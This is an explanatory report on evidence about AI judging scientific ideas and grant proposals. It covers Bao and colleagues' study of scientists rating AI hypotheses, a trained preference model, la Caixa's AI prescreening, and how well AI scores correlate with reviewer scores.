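The largest study of how scientists judge AI-generated ideas is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle and background. The team discarded any puzzle or background with a sentence that closely resembled one of the paper's hypotheses, to avoid giving those hypotheses away. Then 26 models proposed their own hypotheses.

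Each author received five of these ideas and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing the author would be to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The raters therefore knew the problem unusually well, but they were also attached to their own answer.

An idea's probability of being true mattered much more to scientists than its novelty. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher on average. An extra point for novelty added only 0.12, and one for feasibility 0.13. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, which they considered more likely to be true but less novel. Social scientists were more tolerant of improbable ideas than biologists and medical researchers.

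People rarely propose that something will have no effect, and every model did so even less often. A list of hypotheses from AI will therefore tend to leave out this outcome, which is common in real experiments.

Nobody tested whether the ideas were true, so the ratings measure how convincing scientists found them. That is a serious limitation, since experts correctly predicted only about 20% of outcomes on SciPredict.

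### Training a model on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues also had three AI models rate the ideas on the same scales. The AI ratings explained at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings (the correlation never exceeded 0.35). The models gave most ideas similar scores, slightly above the middle of the scale, so these scores are a poor way to rank a backlog of ideas.

The team then trained a model with 14 billion parameters on pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated. It gives each idea a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a scientist is to prefer idea A to idea B:

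1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.7 gives it about 67%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the scientists' preferences, and it pushes the scores further apart when a scientist's ratings were far apart.

The table shows how often each judge picked the idea that the scientist had rated higher.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
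|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest existing scoring model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| The same model, comparing the two ideas directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

Bao and colleagues report that their trained models beat the strongest alternatives by up to 27%. That figure is a relative improvement, and the average gain was 14 percentage points. The 27% also excludes the direct comparisons, which gave the best results for any untrained model. The trained models beat those results by only about six points in biology and four in social science. The true gap is uncertain because o4-mini judged pairs from all four fields.

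o4-mini often gave two ideas nearly the same rating, and a tie probably counted as a wrong answer, so scores below 50% don't mean that its judgment was worse than guessing. Asking for a direct comparison avoids ties, but the answers sometimes changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question. The judges were models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that two human reviewers of conference submissions agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. The trained models scored higher, but the reviewers were judging different material, so this doesn't show that the models judge ideas better than people do. Training also needs plenty of data. A version trained only on chemistry, the smallest field, got 48% of feasibility comparisons right.

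A laboratory could use such a model to put its backlog in roughly the order its scientists would choose. But the model would probably also learn their preference for familiar ideas. Wen and colleagues trained their system on results showing which method performed better, which is closer to what a laboratory needs to know. Few fields have thousands of such comparisons.

### How funders screen proposals

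The la Caixa Foundation, a Spanish charity, has published unusually detailed results from using AI to screen applications. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. Three small language models, trained on past proposals and their review scores, each sort new proposals into a bottom, middle or top class. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two experienced reviewers then quickly read each flagged proposal, and either can send it on to full peer review.

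In 2022 the foundation ran this system alongside its normal process, without letting it affect any decisions. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and one of those won funding. At the programme's success rate of about 5%, 116 proposals picked at random would have included about six winners, so the models were flagging weaker proposals.

The human reviewers didn't catch the one mistake, a flagged proposal that they agreed to drop but that later won. Its description was very different from what usually succeeds in the programme. The reviewers rescued 30 other flagged proposals, none of which reached the final interviews. At a workshop after the trial, they learned that the models may flag unusual or innovative proposals, and asked for their guidelines to stress this. They also worried that knowing the AI's verdict would influence their own.

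The foundation put the system into regular use in 2023. The models flagged 98 of 493 proposals that year, and the reviewers confirmed the removal of 63. In 2025 the models flagged 122 of 714 and the reviewers removed 76, according to a summary of Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* lists 34 funded projects for that year, with a total of €26.6 million. These figures don't show whether the foundation lost a good project, because it never fully reviewed the proposals it removed, so only the 2022 trial could reveal such a mistake.

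The savings are modest. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) note in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* that a full review involves three detailed reports, so 196 quick readings (two for each flagged proposal) replaced 189 detailed reports in 2023. Many of the foundation's evaluators doubted that this was worthwhile, and some suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening.

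A British call for cybersecurity grants went much further, with AI rejecting half the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). CRANE ran the call with funding from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. After a backlash, CRANE promised to reassess all the rejected applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

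Other funders are more cautious. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers but not to judge merit, according to Technopolis Group, a consultancy. The Estonian Research Council plans to test AI evaluation. Mari Moora of the University of Tartu asks in ERR News' *Prorector* whether AI evaluation would treat high-risk ideas fairly, and warns that researchers may start tailoring their writing to the algorithm.

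AI could make it easy to write grant applications that resemble past successes. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* describes AI agents that learn from previously funded applications and then write new ones. A screening system like la Caixa's rewards this similarity, so it might favour these applications.

### How well AI scores match reviewers' scores

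Two recent studies compared AI scores with those of expert reviewers. In one, Sandström and Thelwall used 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. The average correlation between a model's scores and the experts' was 0.22. The highest was 0.33, about half the correlation between one reviewer's scores and another's. It came from a model given only the titles and summaries.

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) tested six models on 2,267 recent British applications. The best model's scores correlated at 0.26 with the average reviewer score and at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers. The model did much worse at matching members of the final funding panels. Its correlation with individual panellists was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panellists.

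Yusuf suggests that AI could help identify the weakest proposals but shouldn't replace the final panel. The harm from AI screening depends on how many proposals it removes. Suppose AI and expert scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.26. Rejecting the half with the lowest AI scores would remove about a third of the proposals that experts would place in their top tenth, compared with 50% under random rejection. Rejecting only the lowest tenth would remove about 4% of them, compared with 10% under random rejection.

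Both studies used models small enough for a funder to run on its own computers, because proposals are confidential. Leading models might match the expert reviewers' judgments more closely. But reviewers often disagree with one another, and neither study measured which projects produced good research.

UKRI plans a similar comparison as part of changes to its grant assessment from October 2026. A trial will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. This would show whether AI can reproduce UKRI's decisions, but not whether a rejection was a mistake, because a rejected application has no results. A funder could learn more by funding a few randomly chosen proposals that AI would reject and comparing their results with those of other funded projects.

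### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence is better for using AI to list candidate methods than for letting it decide which projects go ahead. GPT-5.4 was good at recognising the successful method among four, and materials scientists found about a quarter of the suggestions from a concept graph interesting. A scientist can dismiss a poor suggestion in a few minutes, and a good one may be something they would have missed. The list shouldn't be the only source of ideas, since models propose few null results and their proposals seldom match the method researchers later publish.

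AI also seems to be good at criticising existing work. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* describes a study by two Harvard researchers in which three former journal editors compared ten pairs of reviews and preferred the AI review to the human one 87% of the time. The sample is small, but the AI reviews came from a version of Claude Opus, a much stronger model than those in the grant studies. A scientist could use such a review to find weaknesses in a plan before spending money on it, though that is different from predicting whether the project will succeed.

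Direct comparisons between ideas look more promising for ranking a backlog than separate scores or yes/no answers. The laboratory should ask the model about each pair in both orders and with different wording, and discard any preference that changes. It can also check the ranking against its own past experiments, including failed ones, which CUSP leaves out.

Go/no-go decisions need stronger evidence because a wrong rejection usually goes unnoticed. La Caixa's results support a limited role for AI in screening out weak proposals, as long as people check them, but not a system that rejects half the applicants on its own.

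The evidence for using AI to set research timetables is even weaker. None of the funders' trials tested predicted dates, and on CUSP, GPT-5.4 came within a year of the correct date for only about 36% of the events after its cutoff. A laboratory that wants a timetable could ask the model for the chance of success by each of several dates and record how often those forecasts come true. It would have to include unfinished projects in that record, or it would repeat CUSP's selection problem.
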